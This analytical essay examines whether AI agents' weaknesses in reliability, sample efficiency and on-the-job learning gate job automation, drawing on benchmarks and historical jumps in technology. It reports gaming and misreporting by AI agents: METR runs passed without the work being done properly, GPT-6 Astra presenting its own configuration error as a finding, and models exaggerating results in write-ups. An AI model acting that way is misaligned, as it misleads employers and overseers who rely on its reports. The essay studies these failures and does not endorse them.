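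Operating a computer through its screen is a practical test of reliability, because one task can involve many small actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 15% in October 2024 on OSWorld, which tests agents on short tasks in ordinary desktop programs, when developers had little recorded computer use to train on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the second version of the test, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of its speed, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two versions of the test differ, so the 15% and 72.6% scores aren't directly comparable.

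eWeek also gives GPT-6 Astra's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place to click in professional software, as 92.7%. If the model were no more accurate than that in ordinary programs and couldn't undo a wrong click, it would complete a 20-click errand only 22% of the time. Its much higher score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that it clicks more accurately in ordinary programs, recovers from its mistakes, or both.

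A success rate doesn't show how the agent failed in the other 27% of tasks. An agent that stops and asks for help takes up a few minutes of its employer's time, but one that submits the wrong form and reports success can do lasting damage. A test on a virtual computer also leaves out real customers' records and colleagues who take two days to answer.

Simulated workdays resemble a job more closely. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test in which 18 models had to complete nine-hour days of changing responsibilities while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed less than 20%.

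If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, Fable 5.2 would get through each hour 96% of the time, and a model that completed 20% of its days would do so 84% of the time. A difference of 12 percentage points per hour would therefore produce a difference of 50 points per day. On the same assumption, even Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only 16% of the time.

Results on real office work are less encouraging. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its verdict on whether they could automate its jobs was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% on Epoch AI's grading scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) tested the newer models in November for *How good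 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, and none of the six in that round met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The 65% average shows that models can do much of the work, but an employer who wanted finished work would still have had to use people.

Agents show the same shortfall on freelance work, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Fable 5, with better software around it, now does so on 15.8%. The Decoder puts the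 two results eight months apart, so the share doubled about every three months. Several models contributed to the rise, including Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

METR's horizons are much longer than those AI companies find in their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures published by OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam acknowledges that some tasks employees hand to AI may be impossible, which would make the internal horizons too short. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, with all the instructions supplied and success easy to check. It also found that agents perform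 substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

### Agents that do not report failure

An agent that reports its own failures can be useful long before it stops failing. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of its tasks and correctly flags nine in ten failures. A person then redoes the flagged 9%, and only 1% of the finished work is wrong. If the agent flags nothing, the employer has to check everything or accept ten times as many errors.

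METR's reviews give some reason to doubt that agents complete long tasks reliably. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs passed by the scoring program to be illegitimate, meaning that the agent satisfied the program without properly doing the work. To catch such runs, METR uses software and people to flag suspicious ones, which several reviewers then check. An employer without such reviewers would have accepted the work, so success rates from automatic scoring may overstate how much long work an agent can do unsupervised.

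### One ability or many thresholds

Reliability is partly an ability shared across jobs, so a much better way for agents to notice and repair their own mistakes would help in almost all of them. If the share of mistakes that agents fail to repair dropped from half to a twentieth, the failure rate in Ord's model would fall tenfold and every horizon would become ten times as long. That would be a big change for employers, but it amounts to 3.3 doublings, or just over a year of progress at the recent pace, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

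Jobs would also benefit at different times, because they differ in both the length of their tasks and the errors they can tolerate. In Ord's model, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about three hours to do one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and about 2,800 hours to do 40-hour tasks 99% of the time. Going from the first horizon to the second takes nearly ten doublings, or more than three years at four months per doubling. Nobody has counted how many jobs require about the same horizon.

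Some of what looks like unreliability is poor judgement. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick writes that the weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. In one of METR's November tests, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough. Better error correction would not help an agent that carried out every step of a badly chosen plan correctly.

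The reliability agents need therefore seems to vary by job, so it looks less like a single missing ability that would let them do most jobs at once. Where an employer can check work cheaply and mistakes do little harm, agents can start before they are very reliable. Jobs in which a hidden error is expensive may not be automated until years later, even if the same agent does both kinds of work.

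## Learning from few examples

Even a reliable agent has to learn what a particular employer counts as a mistake, perhaps from only a few examples. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or per hour of experience. Language models have very low sample efficiency during training, when each example changes the weights slightly. They are much more efficient within a session, where they can often learn an unfamiliar notation or a team's naming rules from one or two examples in the context window.

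In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that leading models train on close to a million times as much data as a person takes in by adulthood. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Those figures imply a ratio between 50,000 and a few million.

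The comparison is partly unfair, because a model starts training with random weights and an adult brings years of knowledge to any new task. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, such as ladders and spikes, and people took over 20 minutes to finish it instead of under two. Children also learn from sight and touch, not just words. Patel replies that blind and deaf people receive much less of this sensory data and are just as intelligent. He adds that a fully trained model still needs material from hundreds of experts to add a skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

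Larger models need less data, but size alone can't close the gap. A widely used formula, from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model, relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computation between model size (N) and data (D) in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. That would cut the data it needs by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula describes only current training methods, so a new method could follow a better one.

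### Tasks too small to train for

Developers can afford to train inefficiently because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel accepts that this works for tasks that many employers share, and thinks AI companies' revenue shows how valuable those tasks are. Spreading the cost works less well for tasks that only one employer has.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who thought it would be a long time before AI could do her work. She had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that nobody would gain by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares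 its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

Suppose the pipeline costs $20,000 and saves a technician two hours a month at $40 an hour. The laboratory saves $960 a year and needs 21 years to recover its money. If 10,000 laboratories had exactly the same task, the pipeline would cost each of them $2.

The case weakens if training becomes cheap to set up. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the training itself, although no company offered this as an easy-to-use feature. At $500, the pipeline for the slides would pay for itself in about six months. The biologist could also skip training and put a few dozen labelled slides in a model's context. But labels give answers without explanations, and models learned least from that kind of feedback in the tests by Cheng, Xu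 and colleagues.

Patel asked Amodei why developers buy exercises that train models to use particular programs. Cost also helps explain this. Even if a model learns quickly, teaching it once is cheaper than teaching it separately at every company, as Patel concedes for common tools.

### Skills that nobody can replay

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program checks the results. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that this method requires a skill to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A skill is grindable if thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point in identical simulators.

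Programming meets this condition. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and run the same tests on every result. If only 1% succeed, the developer can still compare about ten successes with 990 failures. Because everything else was the same, the differences show which actions helped.

A lawyer can't argue the same case a thousand times before the same judge, and the verdict may take years. If an AI had a 1% chance of winning a certain kind of case and took six-month cases one at a time, it would wait about 50 years on average for its first win. Even then, it couldn't tell whether it won because of its argument, the witnesses or the jury. Patel makes the same point about building a business or helping a candidate win an election. Kokotajlo expects groups of AI agents to learn by pooling their data, but makes an exception for winning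 a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

As evidence, Patel cites slow progress on computer use. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, so by the usual account models should have improved at computer use about as fast as at programming. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, and building copies of websites and office software takes a lot of labour. He acknowledges other possible causes, including a shortage of good training data that combines text with images, and the length of video input, which takes up about a million tokens of context per hour.

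Slow progress in one field, which could have several causes, can't establish a general rule. Progress in computer use has also sped up since. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 46.7%, and OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though the test settings may differ. This doesn't contradict Patel, who had predicted rapid progress once AI could build accurate copies of applications for itself. But computer use was then only a temporary example, and his argument now depends on work such as litigation, which nobody can copy into a data centre.

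Developers, including Amodei, are betting that wide-ranging practice will generalise even to settings where no model has practised, such as a courtroom. Patel calls this an open empirical question.

### Practising in a simulation the AI builds itself

An AI that can't practise in the real world might practise in its own model of it. EfficientZero, the Atari-playing system that Patel cites (Ye et al., 2021), did this. It played each game for just under two hours (100,000 decisions, each lasting four frames at 60 frames a second). From this, it learned to predict how each possible action would change the game and the score. Before every move, it used those predictions to try out dozens of imagined continuations. Its median score across 26 games was 109% of that of human testers, who had also practised for about two hours.

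Whether EfficientZero learned as efficiently as a person depends on whether its imagined games count as experience. An employer would not count them, because only mistakes in the real world do any harm. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues extended the approach to Minecraft, a much more complex game. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned a simulator from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, practised only inside that simulator, and then found diamonds in the real game.

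Patel's "dreaming" would apply this to office work. He calls the idea much more speculative than self-distillation, with good reason. Atari games have fixed rules and a score on the screen, but a simulated client has to react as the real one would. If the model has little information about her, it will fill the gaps with how clients generally behave. Training then rewards whatever pleases the simulated client, even if it works only because the simulation is wrong. Practice can help an AI learn more from what it has observed about her, but it can't reveal a preference she has never shown.

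### What human efficiency would do with today's computing power

Greenblatt argues that human-level sample efficiency would have consequences far beyond office work. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime of learning, based on 3 × 10¹⁴ a second for 30 years. In 2025, he compared this with the training runs of 10²⁷ operations that he expected soon. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

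lifetimes of learning in one run = 10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) = about 3,300

Enough text exists to supply 3,300 lifetimes of learning. At Patel's figure of 200 million tokens per lifetime, that is about 0.7 trillion tokens, less than 5% of what Llama 3 70B was trained on. Greenblatt concludes that if an AI learned as much as a top human from the same data and computation, developers could produce vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. He therefore expects AI either to remain less sample-efficient than people or to need much more computation per example. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best human learners.

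The figure of 3,300 is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 review of how much computation the brain does includes estimates as high as 10¹⁷ operations a second, at which the same run would equal only about ten lifetimes. A system would also learn much less from its thousandth lifetime of reading than from its first. The argument mainly shows how large the effects would be, and it is evidence about timing only for someone who already considers a leap of that size unlikely.

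Employers would care a lot about how much computation the AI needs per example. Six months of learning is a sixtieth of Greenblatt's 30-year lifetime, or about 5 × 10²¹ operations. On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that would cost about $7,000, less than many firms spend on recruiting someone. If the AI needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain, the same learning would cost $7 million. Companies would then pay for it only where many copies of the AI could use the same lessons, as they do with training now.

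Existing methods, such as EfficientZero's imagined games and self-distillation, mostly reduce the data they need by using more computation. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes reducing both by training extremely large networks in very big steps on small, diverse and carefully filtered datasets. If something like this worked, Greenblatt's argument would imply a jump far larger than the automation of blocked jobs.

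AI could also help to find such a method. Patel thinks it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. Kokotajlo replies that they would only have to speed up ordinary research, which could compress 5 to 15 years of remaining work into one to three. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that AI's need for good data will slow such progress but not stop it, because AI can produce better data than people can supply. If Kokotajlo and Forethought are right, the ability could arrive quickly even though researchers are far from it today.

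### How fast models learn unfamiliar games

Since March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has directly compared how much experience people and models need. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

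The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. The Decoder explains that reasoning between actions doesn't count, and that the scoring squares the ratio to penalise brute force. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore earns 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The best results, from The Decoder for March and ARC Prize's *Results* for later dates, rose very quickly:

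| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The scale became easier during this period. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes changing the baseline from the second-best of ten players to one that reflects more typical play. That change can't explain a rise from under 1% to 100%, and the action counts confirm that the improvement is real. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish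 the games.

The near-perfect scores come from a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses older material. In a simpler set-up, where only the notes the model writes carry over, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with earlier models. The rise from 7.78% to 62.7% was a jump of about two years on a straight-line trend from March to July, but less than a month on an exponential trend through the same points, because scores had already been doubling every few weeks.

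The ability isn't confined to the largest companies either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the competition's ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

Given these results, it is hard to argue that AI needs far more experience than people to learn anything new. However, human testers got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so each game tests roughly ten minutes of learning. The rules never change, every action has an immediate and predictable effect, and players can experiment without bothering other people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on these games and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for employees when Epoch tried them on its own work in November.

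### Whether this is a separate ability

Patel regards sample efficiency and continual learning as one connected problem. A job provides little data, so a worker has to learn a lot from each example and retain it. Models learn this efficiently only in context, where storing information long-term takes a lot of resources. His video editors' job requires both abilities. An AI that never forgot a correction but needed a thousand of them would be no use to him. The AI he has now can, roughly speaking, learn from one correction but forgets it overnight.

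GPT-6 Astra played the same games in ARC Prize's two set-ups. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% when it could keep only its own notes and 98% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. Its score on a test of learning from few examples therefore depended heavily on what it could retain, even over ten minutes.

For most office jobs, Patel seems right that learning from few examples is the hard part of learning on the job, so treating it as a separate gating capability would count the same blocked jobs twice.

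The exceptions are jobs for which developers can't train an AI to a beginner's standard because the necessary experience is scarce or expensive. Robotics is the clearest case. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, which suggests that existing robots could do far more useful work than they now do under AI control. To train the AI, developers have had to collect demonstrations of people picking up dishes and folding laundry in a thousand homes. More efficient training would help with such work even if the robot learned nothing after it was sold. Patel's trial lawyer is a mixed case, since an AI can learn the law from books before its first trial but has to learn how to win from very few trials.

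## Whether other missing abilities would still block automation

Developers have already built models with several abilities that people once thought would be enough to automate office work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel names general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. Models acquired all three to a useful degree but came nowhere near automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, his definition of AGI in that piece. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work.

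People can easily mistake the current obstacle to automation for the last one, because one weakness can hide another. GPT-2's inability to remember a client's preferences from one day to the next hardly mattered when it could barely write a coherent page. The lack of memory began to matter once models could do part of an editor's job. Solving continual learning may expose another weakness, and Patel expects to be asking for further abilities, "X, Y, and Z", by 2030.

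Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for the chance that a run will continue, turns this record into a rough probability. If n supposed last obstacles have fallen and none of them was really the last, then:

chance that the next one is not the last either = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Three obstacles give an 80% chance that another remains after learning on the job, and a 20% chance that learning on the job is the last. If we count general understanding and learning from a few examples as one ability, the 80% becomes 75%. A more serious problem is that some obstacle has to be the last, and the record would look the same until that one was overcome. Patel's list is a reason to doubt any candidate for the last obstacle, but it contains no evidence about learning on the job in particular.

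Other missing abilities can make the jump in automation much smaller. In the earlier example, the jump fell from 48 percentage points to 24 when half of the otherwise ready jobs also needed a second missing ability.

### Whether an AI that learns could acquire the rest

Learning on the job is a more plausible last obstacle to automation than reasoning was, because a worker who can learn can pick up other skills. Patel points out that people don't practice with every program they might ever use before starting work. If an AI could learn as people do, it could make up for poor Excel skills with a few weeks of training.

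In mid-2025, Greenblatt objected that something other than learning limited AI on most useful tasks. Programming agents couldn't match a person given three hours for the work, which is too little time to learn much on the job. He guessed that companies weren't trying harder to make models learn from use because they had easier improvements to make first. That guess fits 2026 less well, now that Google, Cursor and several start-ups are working on the problem.

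He also said that people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly, and adjusting. He thought models were worse than people at both. They couldn't judge their own work reliably enough to learn from it, and they learned less from each outcome. An animator who can't see that a character's walk looks wrong won't fix it through practice unless somebody points it out. If AI has the same difficulty, its judgement has to improve before learning on the job can fill the remaining gaps.

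### Ten abilities and one zero

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a theory of human intelligence to measure what models lack. They divided the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult into ten groups worth up to 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5's only zero was for long-term memory storage, which covers learning and keeping new information. GPT-4 also scored zero in that group.

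One part of that group, applying someone's preferences and corrections consistently without a reminder, is very close to what Patel wants from an editor. Other parts, such as remembering the gist of a film, matter in few jobs.

Memory storage was the worst of several gaps in GPT-5's abilities, and full marks for it would have raised the model's total score only to 67. GPT-5 also scored just 3 points for speed and 4 each for working memory, visual processing and retrieving learned information without making things up.

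How much that gap matters depends on how we combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, treats them more as Kremer's O-ring function treats tasks. Applied to GPT-5's scores, with everything except memory storage unchanged, the two methods give:

| Memory storage score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
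|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 10 | 57% | 0% |
| 5 out of 10 | 62% | 57% |
| 10 out of 10 | 67% | 61% |

With the geometric mean, half marks for memory would raise the overall score enormously, and full marks would add little more. With the ordinary average, improving memory would raise the score modestly, as improving any other ability would. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a similar reason, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. He adds that models "fake persistence" with long contexts and external retrieval. Employers would accept these workarounds if the work got done.

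Only evidence about jobs can show which way of combining the scores is closer to the truth, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. *Continual Learning*, an essay on their paper, notes that the paper gives little detail on how each ability was scored. The essay also distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. A system could keep a perfect record of customers' complaints without getting better at handling them.

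### Why agents fail at freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, the test built from 240 freelance projects, is better evidence because it largely removes the need to learn on the job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) left out projects that required contact with the client, and the professional who did each project supplied the brief and files so that an agent would have enough information to do the work. So when an agent failed, it was usually not because it didn't know a client's unwritten preferences.

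Across roughly 400 evaluations of agents from 2025, the work was of poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete in 35.7%, and inconsistent in 14.8%, and files were corrupt or unusable in 17.6%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch. A competent freelancer would have avoided all of these mistakes, even on a first job for the client.

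The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform Upwork, and an agent with that much practice in 3D modelling might have produced better houses. But every architect's client wants a house's design to stay consistent between views, so developers can train a model to do this before release, and it doesn't have to learn it separately at each firm.

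Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when checking required viewing a building or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness in newer models in July 2026. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. Agents tended to overrate their own work, and results improved when a second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

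AI reviewers can also misjudge work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. An agent that learned from this judge's verdicts would often have learned the wrong lesson, which is the difficulty Greenblatt described.

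Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. The agents could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. This suggests that they failed more because they lacked particular skills than because errors built up over long tasks.

### How fast the other gaps are closing

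Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest scores on the index. It also gives results on two narrower tests, OSWorld 2.1 for operating a computer and Chartography for reading charts.

| Model | Freelance projects | Computer use | Reading charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 83.5% | 44.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 87.2% | 64.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 89.3% | 73.4% |

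GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2, and Opus 5.5 operates a computer almost as well as Fable 5.2, but each completes only about half as many projects as Fable 5.2 does. Of the four models, only Fable 5.2 is near the top on both narrower tests. That would matter a great deal if projects needed both abilities at once, as in Kremer's function, but four models are too few to show that they do.

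Some of the progress since 2025 comes from the test conditions rather than the models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, plus up to 24 hours of work and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The higher limit doesn't make the result less relevant to automation, because an employer would pay $150 for a project that costs $633 on average.

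Since these projects need little learning on the job, the success rate on them is a rough substitute for F, the share of work for which AI has everything except the gating capability. If 80% of jobs also require that capability, as assumed before, adding it in October 2025, when F was 2.5%, would have made another 2 percentage points of work automatable. Thirteen months later, with F at 41.3%, the gain would be 33 points. Although no one had solved continual learning in that time, the potential jump grew about sixteenfold on this crude measure.

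The true figures for whole jobs are probably lower. If a job combined three kinds of project, and AI had an independent 41.3% chance of being able to handle each kind, it could handle all three in 7% of such jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on the index and two similar tests to rise along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions.

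The index leaves out the projects most likely to reveal further obstacles to automation. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring because it requires interaction with a client, and project management because it requires a team. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. An AI could learn a firm's habits perfectly and still be unable to calm an angry customer or get two departments to agree on a deadline.

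### Failures in research and office work

Epoch AI's tests on its own work resemble a job more closely, because it judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked it to design a new one. It produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while a staff designer made a simple, clear one. The model had a record of what its employer liked but couldn't use it to produce good work. A few rounds of correction might have helped, so the failure could still be partly one of learning.

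GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher would probably remember making this error, and so would an AI that could learn on the job, provided somebody told it what had gone wrong. Without that correction, GPT-6 Astra would have been left with a false belief about the other models.

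Ordinary progress has already removed some of these obstacles. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over other tasks in the same way, as it becomes good enough at each. In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 still fell short of the standard for employees, although it completes more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5.1.

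OpenAI's figures cover much more real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours without any help, twice the share in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

A lack of learning could explain that 54-point gap only if serving code depended much more on knowledge that insiders pick up over time. This is plausible, since the code has to fit the company's own machines, and engineers learn a system's quirks when it breaks. Serving code may also just be harder engineering. OpenAI's success rates can't distinguish the two explanations, but an experiment that gave agents the engineers' notes could.

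In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models happened to know about the method already, and they did better but still didn't fully solve the problem.

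Knowing the answer in advance helps more than an employee's notes normally would, so the newer models must also have lacked something else. Experience might still have helped the first two. Senior researchers learn which ideas are worth testing from years of failed experiments, and neither model had a comparable history of its own. Lack of experience is a less likely explanation for the exaggerated write-ups, because the models had their results in front of them.

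### A comparison that would separate the causes

An employer could measure how much of an AI's shortfall comes from a lack of experience by giving the same tasks to three kinds of worker. An agent would do them with and without notes written by a veteran of the job. A newly hired person, qualified in the trade but new to the firm, would also do them with and without the notes. The veteran's colleague, who has been there for years, would do them last. The scores here are invented:

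| Worker | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 | 50 |
| New employee | 70 | 80 |
| Experienced employee | 90 | – |

The new employee has no more experience of the firm than the agent, so experience can't explain the 30-point gap. In this example, experience is worth 20 points to a person, and the notes supply 10 of those. If learning on the job also gave the agent 20 points, it would reach 60, which is still below the new employee's score, so the lack of some other ability would be keeping it out of the job.

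If the agent had instead started at 68, the same gain would bring it to 88, nearly level with the experienced employee. Learning would then be enough to automate the job, which would make it a blocked job in the full sense. If the notes alone took the agent to 88, the employer wouldn't need to wait for continual learning.

The veteran would have to write the notes before seeing the tasks, because otherwise the notes might contain the answers. The judges shouldn't know who did which work, and the tasks should come from ordinary weeks, including the parts that involve other people. An employer would need to repeat the test in several occupations before estimating the size of any jump in automation, because a payroll office and an architect's studio could easily give opposite results.

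Nobody appears to have run the whole comparison. The Remote Labor Index covers part of it by comparing agents with professionals who work from a brief. But it probably overstates human performance, because its human deliverables all come from successful projects, and a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of them too. Asawa and colleagues ran agents with and without experience but had no human scores.

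In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix a small set of issues in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Kwa and colleagues concluded that METR's time horizons are better understood as the time tasks take people who know little about the project. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and just over three hours of a maintainer's time.

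In programming, then, experience helps people a great deal, and agents perform more like skilled newcomers than like the agents that did poorly at animation in the index. This supports Patel more than Greenblatt, at least for code. It may also partly explain why Naam found horizons inside OpenAI and Google to be much shorter than METR's, if those companies measure tasks by how long their own staff would take.

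## Whether earlier advances came suddenly

Even if the inability to learn on the job were all that kept AI out of many jobs, automation would jump only if AI gained that ability over a short time. Past technologies give some idea of how often important advances come suddenly.

AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have improved suddenly, drawing on its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each one, the researchers chose measures with historical data, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and compared each new record with what earlier progress predicted. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least 100. The earlier trend was often too short or uneven for them to be sure, but 12 trends had a large jump that was clearly outside it. Ten events caused all of these, including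 the following:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
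| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these advances were less useful than you would expect from the numbers. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

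Transatlantic flight is the closest parallel to a gating capability. Katja Grace explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that planes had been getting faster since 1903 but couldn't compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. With enough range, the Wright brothers' first plane, which had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. By 1919, when Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 16 hours, planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. The jump grew the longer planes lacked the necessary range, because they kept getting faster in the meantime.

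Grace thinks that people could have predicted the missile's jump in speed. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so had to be far faster than any plane. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have expected this. The equivalent for AI would be to track how many jobs it can't do only because it lacks one ability, which nobody has yet done.

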